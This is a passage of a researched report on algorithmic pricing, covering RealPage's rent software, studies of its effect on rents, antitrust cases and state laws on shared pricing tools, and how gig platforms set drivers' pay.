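A landlord can look up the rents that competing buildings advertise, but she can't normally see what their tenants pay or how many of their apartments are empty. Shared pricing software can let her benefit from this information without showing it to her. The largest supplier in the United States is RealPage, whose main product is AI Revenue Management, formerly called YieldStar. RealPage also owns Lease Rent Options (LRO), a former competitor it bought in 2017. Renters sued RealPage and its clients over the software, and a federal court has approved a settlement that pays renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

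The software starts with private data pooled from landlords. Reporters found that YieldStar collects occupancy rates, lease renewals, discounts and the rents charged by other landlords who use it, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*. RealPage says it combines and anonymizes rents to estimate how sensitive tenants are to price. LRO needs less private data from competitors. Pooling the data can affect rents even if each landlord acts alone, since a landlord who learns that nearby buildings are full may raise her rent.

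The software uses these data to recommend a rent for each type of apartment. The recommendation depends on whose profit the software maximizes. If one building raises its rent by $50, some tenants move to the building next door, and the first landlord loses their rent. If the software maximized only her profit, it would count this as a loss. If it maximized the combined profit of both buildings, it would count those tenants' rent as income next door and recommend a higher rent for each building. The same markup rule applies, but with a lower elasticity, because tenants have fewer alternatives when many landlords raise rents together.

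Outsiders don't know whether RealPage's software calculates the best rent for each client individually or the rents that would raise the profits of all its clients together. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, say that the software almost certainly uses clients' data to forecast demand, but that it could do so for either purpose.

High recommended rents also raise actual rents only if landlords follow them. If every other building charges more, a landlord can fill her apartments by charging slightly less. The Justice Department's complaint alleged that RealPage discouraged this by pressuring landlords to accept its recommendations. The company urged clients to turn on a setting that accepted them automatically, and a manager who rejected one had to give a business reason, separately for each floor plan. RealPage says that landlords can follow, change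 or ignore its recommendations. Managers reportedly accept them 80 to 90 percent of the time, though they might do so because the recommendations are profitable.

### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim had better data on adoption than the German researchers. They listed which property managers used pricing software, when each had started and which program it had chosen. Their sources included press releases, managers' social media profiles and archived surveys from an industry conference. They combined the list with annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings, and about a quarter of them used the software.

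The data identify each building's manager only as of 2019, so the researchers may have counted some buildings as adopters before their 2019 managers took over. The researchers argue that this error would make the differences between adopters and other buildings look smaller than they were.

Calder-Wang and Kim first tested whether the software simply tracks demand better, which is the main alternative explanation to coordination. They compared adopters with other buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. From 2008 to 2010, during the recession, adopters charged lower rents and filled more apartments. From 2014 to 2016, as the economy recovered, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Coordinating landlords would have no reason to charge less than their competitors in a recession, so the software evidently helped landlords respond to demand, and some tenants paid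 less as a result.

The recovery is harder to interpret, because both explanations predict higher rents and more vacancies. The researchers therefore looked at how many nearby buildings used the same program. Adopters with more of these buildings nearby charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Better tracking of demand alone can't produce this combination, but costs that rose across a neighborhood could. The number of nearby buildings using the other company's program made no significant difference.

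For a more direct test, the researchers estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments. They used this to calculate the markup each building would charge if it maximized its own profit, and the markup it would charge if all users of the same program maximized their joint profit. Subtracting either markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. If the theory behind the markup is correct, this cost should be unrelated to factors that affect a building's market power but not its expenses. Before RealPage bought LRO in 2017, joint maximization among users of each program fit the data better than independent maximization, but the researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two programs. The result for the merged company was inconclusive, perhaps because RealPage continued to run the programs separately.

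The two markups differed by $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate a total of about $1.5 billion a year across 4.2 million apartments, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to $1.26 billion. They stress that they tested whether rents fit a pattern of joint profit maximization and did not observe landlords or software coordinating.

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It calculated that coordination through RealPage's programs cost tenants in buildings that used them an average of $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, and more than $100 a month in six large metropolitan areas. It put the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion.

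The Council first estimates the elasticity of demand facing all the users of a program as a group. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for the whole market. The Council places each group between these values in proportion to its share of apartments. It then uses the group's elasticity and local rents to calculate the group's markup, and subtracts the markup that buildings would charge if they set rents independently.

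For example, suppose that users of one program control a quarter of a city's apartments and that each apartment has a marginal cost of $1,000 a month. The group's elasticity is 4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.08. The markup rule gives a rent of about $1,325 for the group and $1,264 for a building acting alone, so coordination adds about $61 a month to each tenant's rent.

This calculation estimates how much coordination would cost if it happened. The Council assumed that it did, based on Calder-Wang and Kim's tests, so the $70 figure is not independent evidence of coordination. Most of the gap between $25 and $70 must come from the methods, because rents rose far too little between 2019 and 2023 to explain it. The Council used averages for whole metropolitan areas, while Calder-Wang and Kim modeled which buildings tenants see as alternatives.

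The Council calls its total a lower bound because landlords without the software may also raise rents when their competitors do. But the total is a lower bound only if landlords who use the software fully coordinate. If they follow only some recommendations, or if the software calculates each building's rent separately, the true cost could be far below $3.8 billion.

Neither estimate rules out the possibility that landlords had better information but still competed. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), sets out a way to separate rents that pooled information could explain from those that would require landlords to punish one another for cutting prices. If pooled information is enough to explain the observed rents, a rule against sharing private data would still change rents, but it would be wrong to call the existing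 ones collusive.

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, in an argument published by PYMNTS, point out that an apartment building can't add units when a neighbor raises its rent. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave the neighbor, so the two compete less and gain less from coordinating. This could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is only $25. It also offers an innocent explanation for some vacancies, since a landlord may leave an apartment empty hoping to rent it for more later.

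The effects in the table are in different units, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Market | How adoption was identified | Size of effect | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German gas stations | Sudden changes in pricing behavior | Margins up about 15% on average and almost 40% where all stations adopted | Other changes made by the brands at the same time |
| Swedish gas stations | Records of each station's software | Margins somewhat lower with AI | Too few AI stations to generalize |
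| Allergy medicines at US online retailers | Timing of price changes | Prices up 5% in a simulation | Differences in service or customers |
| Amazon marketplace sellers | A repricing company's records | Market prices down nearly 10% at first, but up 11.4% after resetting in small markets | Sellers' plans to change prices anyway |
| Amazon's Project Nessie | FTC complaint | Over $1 billion in added profit, 2016–2018 | An attempt to stop unsustainably low prices |
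| US apartments, 2019 | Surveys, press releases and social media | $25 a month per apartment | Better tracking of demand or shared information |
| US apartments, 2023 | RealPage's usage figures by metropolitan area | $70 a month per apartment | Less coordination than the estimate assumes |

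## How antitrust law treats pricing algorithms

If the two phone-case shops from earlier sections charge the same high price, whether they have broken US law depends on how they came to charge it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts take all three words to mean some form of agreement. If the owners agreed on the price, they have committed a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Neither has broken the law if each worked out alone that a price cut would only start a price war, even though customers pay the same in both cases.

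### What counts as an agreement

An agreement can be unspoken, and plaintiffs can prove one with circumstantial evidence, but similar prices alone are not enough. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about casino hotels in Atlantic City, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed three kinds of additional evidence, which lawyers call plus factors: a motive to fix prices, behavior that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances between rivals.

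A court then asks whether the agreement is unreasonable. Some agreements, such as price fixing between competitors, are illegal per se, meaning the court presumes harm and won't hear arguments that the price was fair. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show harm to competition in a particular market and lets the defendant point to benefits, such as better forecasts of demand. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs rarely win them.

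Competitors can also fix prices through a company that deals with all of them, which is called a **hub-and-spoke conspiracy**. The company is the hub, its contract with each competitor is a spoke, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. The arrangement can be illegal per se as price fixing only if there is a rim, because otherwise it is just a set of separate contracts.

The law professor Donald Turner gave the classic defense of the agreement requirement in 1962. He argued that a court can't sensibly order a company to ignore how its rivals will react, and that judges who tried to forbid high prices would end up setting prices themselves. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that rivals who keep prices high by mutual understanding have in effect agreed, and that penalties could deter them. Courts have mostly sided with Turner. His argument is weaker for software,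 because a court could order a company to remove a particular rule from its pricing program.

### Rivals who program their bots together

In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on prices and then set their software to follow the agreement. The next year, the British competition authority fined another poster seller, Trod, about £163,000. Trod and a rival had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used repricing software to keep to the deal.

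The software made no legal difference in either case, because the agreement would have been just as illegal if the sellers had set every price by hand. But if each phone-case shop sets its program to match the other's price without discussing it, a court would see only parallel conduct. The programs could be identical whether or not the owners had agreed on prices, so the owners' messages are more useful to investigators than their code.

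### Rivals who give private data to one vendor

The Justice Department sued RealPage over its rental software in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. It alleged that they had illegally agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that made competing landlords' rents move together. It also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software, because a competitor could match its data only by making similar deals with landlords. RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

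The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms. When the software recommends a rent for a building, it can generally use only public information and the owner's private data. RealPage can still train the underlying models on other landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. Existing models can't distinguish between areas within a state, and future models trained on sensitive private data can't distinguish between areas within the country.

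A narrow exception lets owners without enough rental history borrow data from another owner's building. That building must be in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage can't give the same borrowed data to competing owners.

The settlement also bars RealPage from impeding landlords who want to reject a recommendation, and each landlord must choose her own settings for accepting recommendations automatically. If the software limits rent increases, it must limit decreases equally, because the department had alleged that built-in "guardrails" tended to push rents up. RealPage must also stop using market surveys to collect private data and stop hosting discussions of pricing strategy. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

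These terms make it much harder for a landlord's software to react to a vacancy or a discount next door. RealPage can still learn from competitors' old leases how tenants respond to rents, which helps with forecasting but is little use for punishing a competitor's recent rent cut. The law firm Taft tells landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they can carry on mostly as before. Whether tenants will pay less depends on how much of the earlier rent increases came from coordination, which the rent studies could not settle.

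Litigation continued after the federal settlement. RealPage argued that the settlement left nine states with nothing to sue over (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The court refused to dismiss the states' case around the end of September 2026 (the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). In the District of Columbia's separate case, two more landlords settled for $9.3 million in September, and a judge has since canceled the March 2027 trial date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

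Of the six landlords in the federal case, Cortland, Greystar and LivCor settled with the Justice Department in 2025. Willow Bridge followed in July 2026 (McConnell, Pandya and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement with Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*). LivCor also agreed to pay the nine states $7 million. The renters' class action covers people who leased apartments priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled that suit deny wrongdoing, and the settlement is not a court finding that they fixed rents.

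**Agri Stats** was accused of weakening competition by sharing data, without recommending prices. It collects prices, output and costs from meat processors' accounting systems, puts them in a common format, and sends the processors detailed reports. Grocers and restaurants could not get the same information. In May 2026 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement, which a court must approve. Agri Stats would have to stop providing sales reports and private prices, stop reporting production, cost and labor data for individual companies or plants, and offer most of its remaining information to buyers.

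The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, called the Agri Stats settlement a "slap on the wrist" (*Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, 2026). Opening the reports to buyers may not lower prices. When Denmark's competition authority published concrete makers' actual prices in the 1990s to help buyers, prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, probably because each maker could see its rivals' discounts. The settlement's limits on how detailed and current the reports can be therefore matter more than buyers' access to them.

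### One vendor, with and without pooled data

Two appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about pricing software that Cendyn supplies to hotels. The complaints concerned largely the same products, and both alleged that hotels accepted about 90 percent of the recommended prices.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the Las Vegas case, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. They challenged only each hotel's license with Cendyn, and they did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data in another's recommendations. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the licenses did not restrain competition in hotel rooms, so it did not need to apply the rule of reason. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all charge more for a late checkout, but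 each still wants to win guests from the others.

The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, objected in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the Ninth Circuit panel's ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny. This somewhat overstates the ruling, because the judges said their analysis might change if a vendor shared hotels' confidential data and left open whether a hotel can give a vendor binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

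In the Atlantic City case, the guests did allege that the software pooled the hotels' data. They also alleged that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its prices, and that one of its executives urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the guests had not explained how the software combined the data. In July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal, reasoning that plaintiffs can't be expected to describe secret software before they have had a chance to inspect it.

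The judges found the empty rooms especially suspicious because casinos make most of their money from gambling, which gives them an extra reason to fill their hotels. They wrote that they could think of no explanation except collusion, but there are others. US consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over the same three years, and landlords who used pricing software also charged more and had more vacancies when demand was recovering. The guests only had to make a plausible claim at this stage, but they will need much better evidence to win.

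The International Center for Law & Economics had asked the Third Circuit whether gas stations that use the same spreadsheet formula would also be conspiring. The court said no, because spreadsheets used separately don't pool competitors' private data. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC. Under that test, if a person can't legally collect every company's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either.

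The law firm Arnold & Porter describes a break between the two courts in Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), but the difference in the complaints explains much of it. The lawsuits against Yardi, another supplier of rental software, fit the same pattern:

| Case | Were rivals' private data pooled? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| United States v. RealPage | Alleged | Settlement approved, May 2026 |
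| United States v. Agri Stats | Alleged | Settlement proposed, May 2026 |
| Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars | Alleged | Dismissal reversed, July 2026 |
| Duffy v. Yardi | Alleged | Not dismissed; Yardi was seeking to win without a trial in March 2026 |
| Mach v. Yardi | Alleged, but the evidence showed otherwise | Judgment for Yardi, October 2025 |
| Gibson v. Cendyn | Not alleged | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 |

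In *Mach*, a case in a California trial court, the parties agreed to begin by gathering evidence on what Yardi's software did with clients' data. The renters lost at summary judgment after the evidence showed that the software did not use one client's confidential rents to price another's apartments. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind to reach that stage. In *Duffy*, a federal judge in Seattle ruled in December 2024 that the renters had alleged a per se illegal conspiracy. Multifamily Dive reports that he has since dismissed ten out-of-state companies because his court has no jurisdiction over them, but Yardi remains a defendant.

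Data pooling is a practical dividing line because experts can check for it in the code, but it doesn't match the economic effects very well. Landlords who pool data may use it only to forecast demand better, while a vendor using only public data could keep prices high by giving every client a program that never starts a price war. Under *Gibson*, the second arrangement would probably be legal unless the clients had agreed to it.

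### New state laws on shared software

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. As Greenberg Traurig explains, the law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already largely illegal. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the recommended price, and this could apply even where competitors have no agreement.

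The legislature did not define coercion. A vendor's threat to cut off a landlord for charging less would almost certainly qualify. Scoring managers on how often they override the vendor's prices might also qualify, but courts will have to decide.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A plaintiff must still describe a plausible conspiracy, but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This lower standard applies to every conspiracy claim under the state's antitrust law, whether or not it involves software, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*. Opponents complain that the law doesn't distinguish between public and private data. A repricing tool that tracks rivals' posted prices on Amazon could therefore count as a common pricing algorithm, although using it would still be legal without a conspiracy or coercion.

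New York, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed laws specifically about rents. Connecticut's ban, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to software that uses competitors' private data to advise a landlord on rents or on whether to leave an apartment empty, but not to reports that only summarize existing rents. The ban could be stricter than RealPage's federal settlement, which permits models trained on competitors' old leases. New Jersey's Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, prohibits certain ways of coordinating rents, including through algorithms and sensitive data.

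New York's law, in force since December 2025, restricts software that collects rents or lease terms from several owners and recommends what to charge, even if the information is public. RealPage sued, arguing that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment. Its request to block enforcement was pending in January 2026, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). A ban that covers public data is harder to evade, but it stops a small landlord from buying a tool that does what she could do herself by reading advertisements.

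### Employers who share data about pay

Antitrust law also applies to employers, who compete to hire workers. If two hospitals agree on nurses' wages, the agreement is per se illegal, whether they make it in person or through software. Sharing pay data without agreeing on wages usually falls under the rule of reason. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee sue oil companies that had exchanged detailed salary data, partly because such exchanges can make it easier to hold pay down.

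Employers used to have a rough guide to which pay surveys were safe. Under federal guidance from the 1990s for the health industry, agencies would normally not challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five employers contributed, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because they were concerned that modern software can draw useful conclusions about competitors from old or combined data.

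In 2022 three poultry companies agreed to pay $84.8 million to settle Justice Department claims that they had shared information about plant workers' wages and benefits through a consultant. In January 2025 the department and the FTC issued guidelines warning employers that sharing pay data through an algorithm can be illegal too. California's AB 325 includes pay to employees and contractors in its definition of a price, so a tool that recommends wages using several employers' data could count as a common pricing algorithm. The proposed settlement with Agri Stats would stop it from reporting labor data for individual companies or plants.

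These rules don't apply to an employer that sets pay from its own data about its workers. For example, a ride-hailing company can predict the lowest fare each driver will accept without a competitor's help.

### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dye makers, the Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. If one company privately tells a rival what it plans to charge, and the rival stays in the market, courts presume that the rival used the information.

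The court applied this idea to software in 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies shared a booking system called Eturas, whose administrator sent them a message announcing a 3 percent limit on online discounts and then built the limit into the system. The court held that judges could presume that an agency had taken part if it knew of the message, unless it objected publicly, reported the matter to the authorities or rebutted the presumption with other evidence. Merely sending the message did not prove that an agency had read it.

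A hotel that keeps using a vendor's recommendations while knowing that the vendor pools competitors' data might be easier to hold liable in Europe than in the United States. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company is responsible for its algorithm's conduct much as it is for an employee's. But European law lets companies adapt intelligently to what they see their rivals do. If two shops' algorithms learn to keep prices high from market data alone, the shops have had no contact that could count as a concerted practice.

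### When there is no agreement

Those two shops would also be safe under the Sherman Act. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition, doesn't require an agreement. But in a 1984 case about makers of a gasoline additive, a federal appeals court limited its use, holding that the FTC needed evidence such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason. The FTC's claim over Amazon's Project Nessie relies on Section 5 and could show how far the law reaches, since other stores allegedly just followed Amazon's prices. The FTC would have a much harder case against a company that bought an ordinary profit-maximizing program.

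Researchers have therefore proposed rules that deal with the software, the data or the market itself.

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for price cuts. A regulator can test a program, unlike a manager's reasoning, by feeding it invented price histories and seeing how it responds. This would require the working program and realistic inputs.

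It is hard to tell punishment from competition. Suppose the two coffee shops from earlier sections both charge $1 above cost, and one cuts its markup to 50 cents. The other shop would earn the most that day with a markup of 75 cents. A program that went down to 25 cents would be giving up profit, perhaps to discourage another cut, but perhaps to win back regular customers or clear old stock. A strict ban on punishment might stop sellers from offering these bargains. It also wouldn't cover high prices that don't depend on punishment, such as those set by programs that never learn to undercut. Even the Q-learning programs might be hard to classify, since they cut their prices after a rival raised its price as well as after a rival cut it.

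**Auditing for regret.** Hartline and colleagues' audit for swap regret (the profit a seller missed by not replacing one price with another) would examine results instead of code. The regulator would need the seller's prices, sales and costs, and an estimate of what it would have sold at other prices. The outcome depends heavily on the cost figures. If the two e-book shops from the section on Q-learning always charged $10, either could have earned $8 more a day by charging $9, so both would fail. If each copy carried an $8 royalty, neither would have gained by charging $9, so both would pass. A shop might therefore pass by exaggerating its costs.

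The audit could also fail the wrong shop. When the slow coffee shop set its markup at $1.50 and the fast one replied with $1.25, the slow shop earned $45. It would have earned about $51 with a markup of $1.13 against the same $1.25. The slow shop would therefore fail the audit, while the fast shop, whose software makes the high price possible, would pass. Strict enforcement could also discourage stable weekly prices and price experiments, in which sellers sometimes charge an unprofitable price on purpose. The regulator would also need enough data to distinguish lasting regret from ordinary learning.

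In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied how an online marketplace could encourage price competition. A platform can give cheaper sellers more prominent positions, which makes undercutting more profitable. This requires only price data, which the platform already has. In their simulations with Q-learning programs, however, a simple rule was not always enough, because the programs could take turns being cheapest and share the profits. A rule that also used past prices, and let a seller that cut its price keep its position, broke up this rotation.

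Amazon already favors the cheapest seller, and the price cycles there illustrate the weakness of the simple rule. Under the stronger rule, shoppers see fewer alternatives and might miss a better product that costs more to make. A platform that earns a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices. Gas stations and most landlords don't sell through a platform that could impose such a rule.

Limits on the data that pricing algorithms can use would be the easiest proposal to enforce, because agencies can inspect contracts, data feeds and training records. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one language model could not see its rival's past prices, which the researchers see as support for the Justice Department's approach to RealPage. But a limit on private data would not have affected the German gas stations, since their prices were public by law, and hiding public prices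 would make it harder for drivers to find cheap fuel. Limits on pooled rental data could also make forecasts less accurate, and more accurate forecasts can lower rents in a recession.

**Reviewing mergers.** Merger review is the only one of these proposals that would let officials act before prices rise. They could ask which pricing software each company uses, what that software maximizes, and whether the merger would lead more of the market to use the same program. Keppo and colleagues found that a patient agent paired with an impatient one charged less than two patient agents did, so they suggest also checking whether a merger would give competitors the same pricing objective. Merger review would not catch competitors that choose the same vendor without merging, and blocking a deal could prevent savings. Officials would also have to predict how software will develop. The Justice Department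 reviewed RealPage's 2017 purchase of LRO and allowed it, then sued over the combined company's products seven years later.

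## How algorithms set workers' pay

A ride-hailing company can set its drivers' pay from its own records of trips and of the offers that drivers accepted or refused.

### From the rider's price to the driver's offer

Suppose Lena wants a 10-mile ride that takes about 20 minutes, and her app quotes $25. According to Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), the company sets this price before she requests the ride, so it doesn't yet know who will drive her.

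The software then chooses a driver. Uber says the choice depends on who is online nearby, what type of car the rider wants and how long each driver would take to arrive. The software doesn't always pick the closest driver, because it is designed to complete as many trips as possible across the area and to leave drivers where they are likely to get another request.

Say the software picks Omar, who is two minutes away, and offers him $16. Uber doesn't list Lena's price among the details of these offers. If Omar declines or lets the offer lapse, the software offers the trip to another driver, Priya. She is ten minutes away, and Uber pays more for a long pickup, so her offer is $19.50. Lena pays $25 either way, so Uber keeps $9 if Omar takes the trip and $5.50 if Priya does.

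Omar goes back to waiting, which is unpaid. Dubal's 2023 article, *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, puts waiting at roughly 40 percent of drivers' time on the job. Uber says that drivers can turn down any request without penalty. In the past, though, it told Californian drivers in *Upcoming changes to the driver app* that they would always see a trip's fare, destination and distance only if they had accepted five of their last ten requests. Uber said the rule was meant to shorten pickup times, which had risen by 56 percent.

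Delivery pay works in a similar way. DoorDash's *How Dasher Pay Works* lists base pay of $2 to $10 or more per offer, depending on time, distance and "desirability", with higher pay for orders that workers tend to avoid. One driver told the Asbury Park Press in 2024 that he got $2 on about 85 percent of his deliveries, and that the amount rises as more drivers decline an order.

If the pay for an order starts at $2 and rises after each refusal, the process works like an auction. The order goes to the first worker who accepts the current offer, and the company doesn't need to know anything about that worker. But the company could also use the refusals to estimate the least each worker will accept, and then offer that worker less on every order.

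### Fixed rates, upfront offers and the take rate

Before upfront offers, a driver could work out what a trip should pay. Dubal cites a Washington State law that required at least $1.17 per mile and $0.34 per minute. At those rates, Lena's trip pays $11.70 for distance and $6.80 for time, a total of $18.50 for any driver. When Uber moves a city to upfront offers, it stops posting its time and distance rates and tells drivers to judge each offer by the amount shown.

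If Lena pays $25 and her driver gets $18.50, the take rate (the platform's share of her payment) is 6.50/25, or 26 percent.

| How the company sets pay | Lena pays | Driver gets | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of the fare | $25 | $18.75 | 25% |
| Fixed time and distance rates | $25 | $18.50 | 26% |
| Upfront offer to Omar | $25 | $16.00 | 36% |
| Upfront offer to Priya | $25 | $19.50 | 22% |

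If Lena's price rose to $30, a driver on a fixed share would get $22.50. A driver on fixed rates would still get $18.50, unless the company added surge pay. Under upfront offers, the driver's pay could rise by any amount or not at all.

Upfront offers have an advantage for drivers who know the city. Under the old rates, as Fortune explained in 2016, a driver who found a shortcut earned less while the passenger's fare stayed the same. With an upfront offer, a driver who takes a shortcut usually still gets the full amount offered.

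Uber says its average US take rate is about 20 percent after subtracting insurance. By its own figures, insurance made up 31 percent of the average fare in California in December 2025 and 14 percent in Colorado. If Uber also kept 20 percent in California, drivers there would get less than half of what riders pay. Uber argues that insurance shouldn't count as money it keeps because states impose the cost. That is reasonable for judging Uber's profit, but the gap between what riders pay and what drivers receive is much larger than 20 percent.

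The take rate on a single trip can also mislead. In spring 2026 Consumer Reports compared riders' and drivers' receipts for the same trips in Portland, Oregon. Uber objected that the riders and drivers were within a few feet of each other, so the drivers earned almost nothing for the pickup and the take rate looked unusually high. If pay works as Uber describes, the comparison overstated the typical take rate, but Uber's objection doesn't show by how much.

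Besides pickup distance, the take rate can depend on local supply and demand. In Romania, Uber tells drivers that its fee may be higher in areas with many drivers and few requests, though it intends the weekly average to stay the same. Drivers in such areas have few other offers, and the standard theory of monopsony predicts that they will be paid less.

### How much an employer can underpay

A formula shows how far an employer with monopsony power can underpay. Let v be the value of an hour's work to the employer and w the hourly wage. In this section, e is the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage by which the hours people offer the employer rise when it raises pay by 1 percent.

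A 1 percent raise costs the company an extra 1 percent of w on every hour that people already work. It also brings in e percent more hours, each worth v − w to the company. At the most profitable wage the cost and the gain are equal, so w = e(v − w). Solving for w gives the monopsony rule:

w = v·e/(1 + e)

If an hour's work is worth $20 and e is 4, the company pays 20 × 4/5 = $16. If e is 1, it pays 20 × 1/2 = $10. The work is the same, but in the second case fewer people leave when pay is low. This wage rule is the counterpart of the markup rule for prices, under which a shop charges more when its customers react less to price.

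Many drivers keep several apps open and take the best offer, which is called multi-apping and is allowed by Uber's contracts. If Omar can get $17 from Lyft for a similar trip, he won't take Uber's $16. A driver who uses only one app and has a car payment due on Friday has a much lower e. So the rule gives a company a reason to find out which kind each driver is.

To see what that knowledge is worth, suppose a company gains $21, before wages, from each hour of work. Five people would work for it, and the lowest hourly wages they would accept are $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16. If the company must pay everyone the same, its most profitable wage is $14, at which it hires four people and gains $7 an hour on each.

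| What the company can tell | Hourly wages | People hired | Company's gain | Workers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $14 for everyone | 4 | $28 | $12 |
| The lowest three from the other two | $12 and $16 | 5 | $37 | $8 |
| Each person's lowest acceptable wage | $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16 | 5 | $45 | $0 |

With full information, the company's gain rises by $17. Of this, $12 comes from the four people it would have hired anyway and $5 from the fifth, who had no job at the single wage. With rougher information, the person who would work for $14 gets a raise to $16, while the three who would work for less each lose $2 an hour.

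Gig companies can collect this information more easily than most shops. ZipRecruiter had to guess a customer's willingness to pay from one registration form. A driver may answer dozens of offers in a week, and Kala points out that logging in, waiting, accepting and rejecting all generate data about her preferences. If she keeps turning down $11 for one kind of trip and accepting $13, her lowest acceptable pay is probably somewhere in between. The estimate will be rough, because her answer also depends on how tired she is and what other apps are offering. She could also refuse low offers on purpose to look more demanding, but each refusal means more unpaid waiting.

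The monopsony rule fails for people who work toward an earnings target. A driver who goes home once she has made $200 works eight hours at $25 an hour and ten hours at $20. Her labor supply elasticity, e, is negative, so cutting her pay gets the company more work, at least until she quits. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes a Lyft driver called Nicole who had the same $200 target and found within two months that it took longer to reach. This could be because the company had learned her target, but it could also be because her city had more drivers or fewer riders.

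### What Dubal means by algorithmic wage discrimination

Dubal calls pay of this kind algorithmic wage discrimination. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* defines it as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on things such as location, behavior, supply and demand. The definition also covers software that decides who gets work. If Omar and Priya both earn $15 per trip, but the software sends him three trips an hour and her two, he makes $45 an hour and she makes $30.

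She distinguishes pay that depends only on a worker's productivity, which is more common among employees, from pay that companies also base on market conditions and personal data to keep labor costs down. She finds the second kind mostly among gig workers whom companies treat as independent contractors. Companies that don't want to count as employers can't easily order people to work at certain times and places, so they use changing offers to steer them.

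The definition is broader than individualized pay, which depends on data about the particular worker. Read literally, it could include a surge that pays every driver downtown an extra $5, since a driver in the suburbs doing similar work would earn less. Several familiar pay practices are easy to confuse with individualized pay:

| Practice | What pay depends on | When it becomes individualized pay |
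|---|---|---|
| Surge pay | Demand in an area | If drivers in the same place at the same time get different surges because of their own data |
| Piece rates | Number of items or trips completed | If the rate per item depends on who does the work |
| Performance bonuses | Results measured against a target | If software sets each person's target or reward from a prediction about her |
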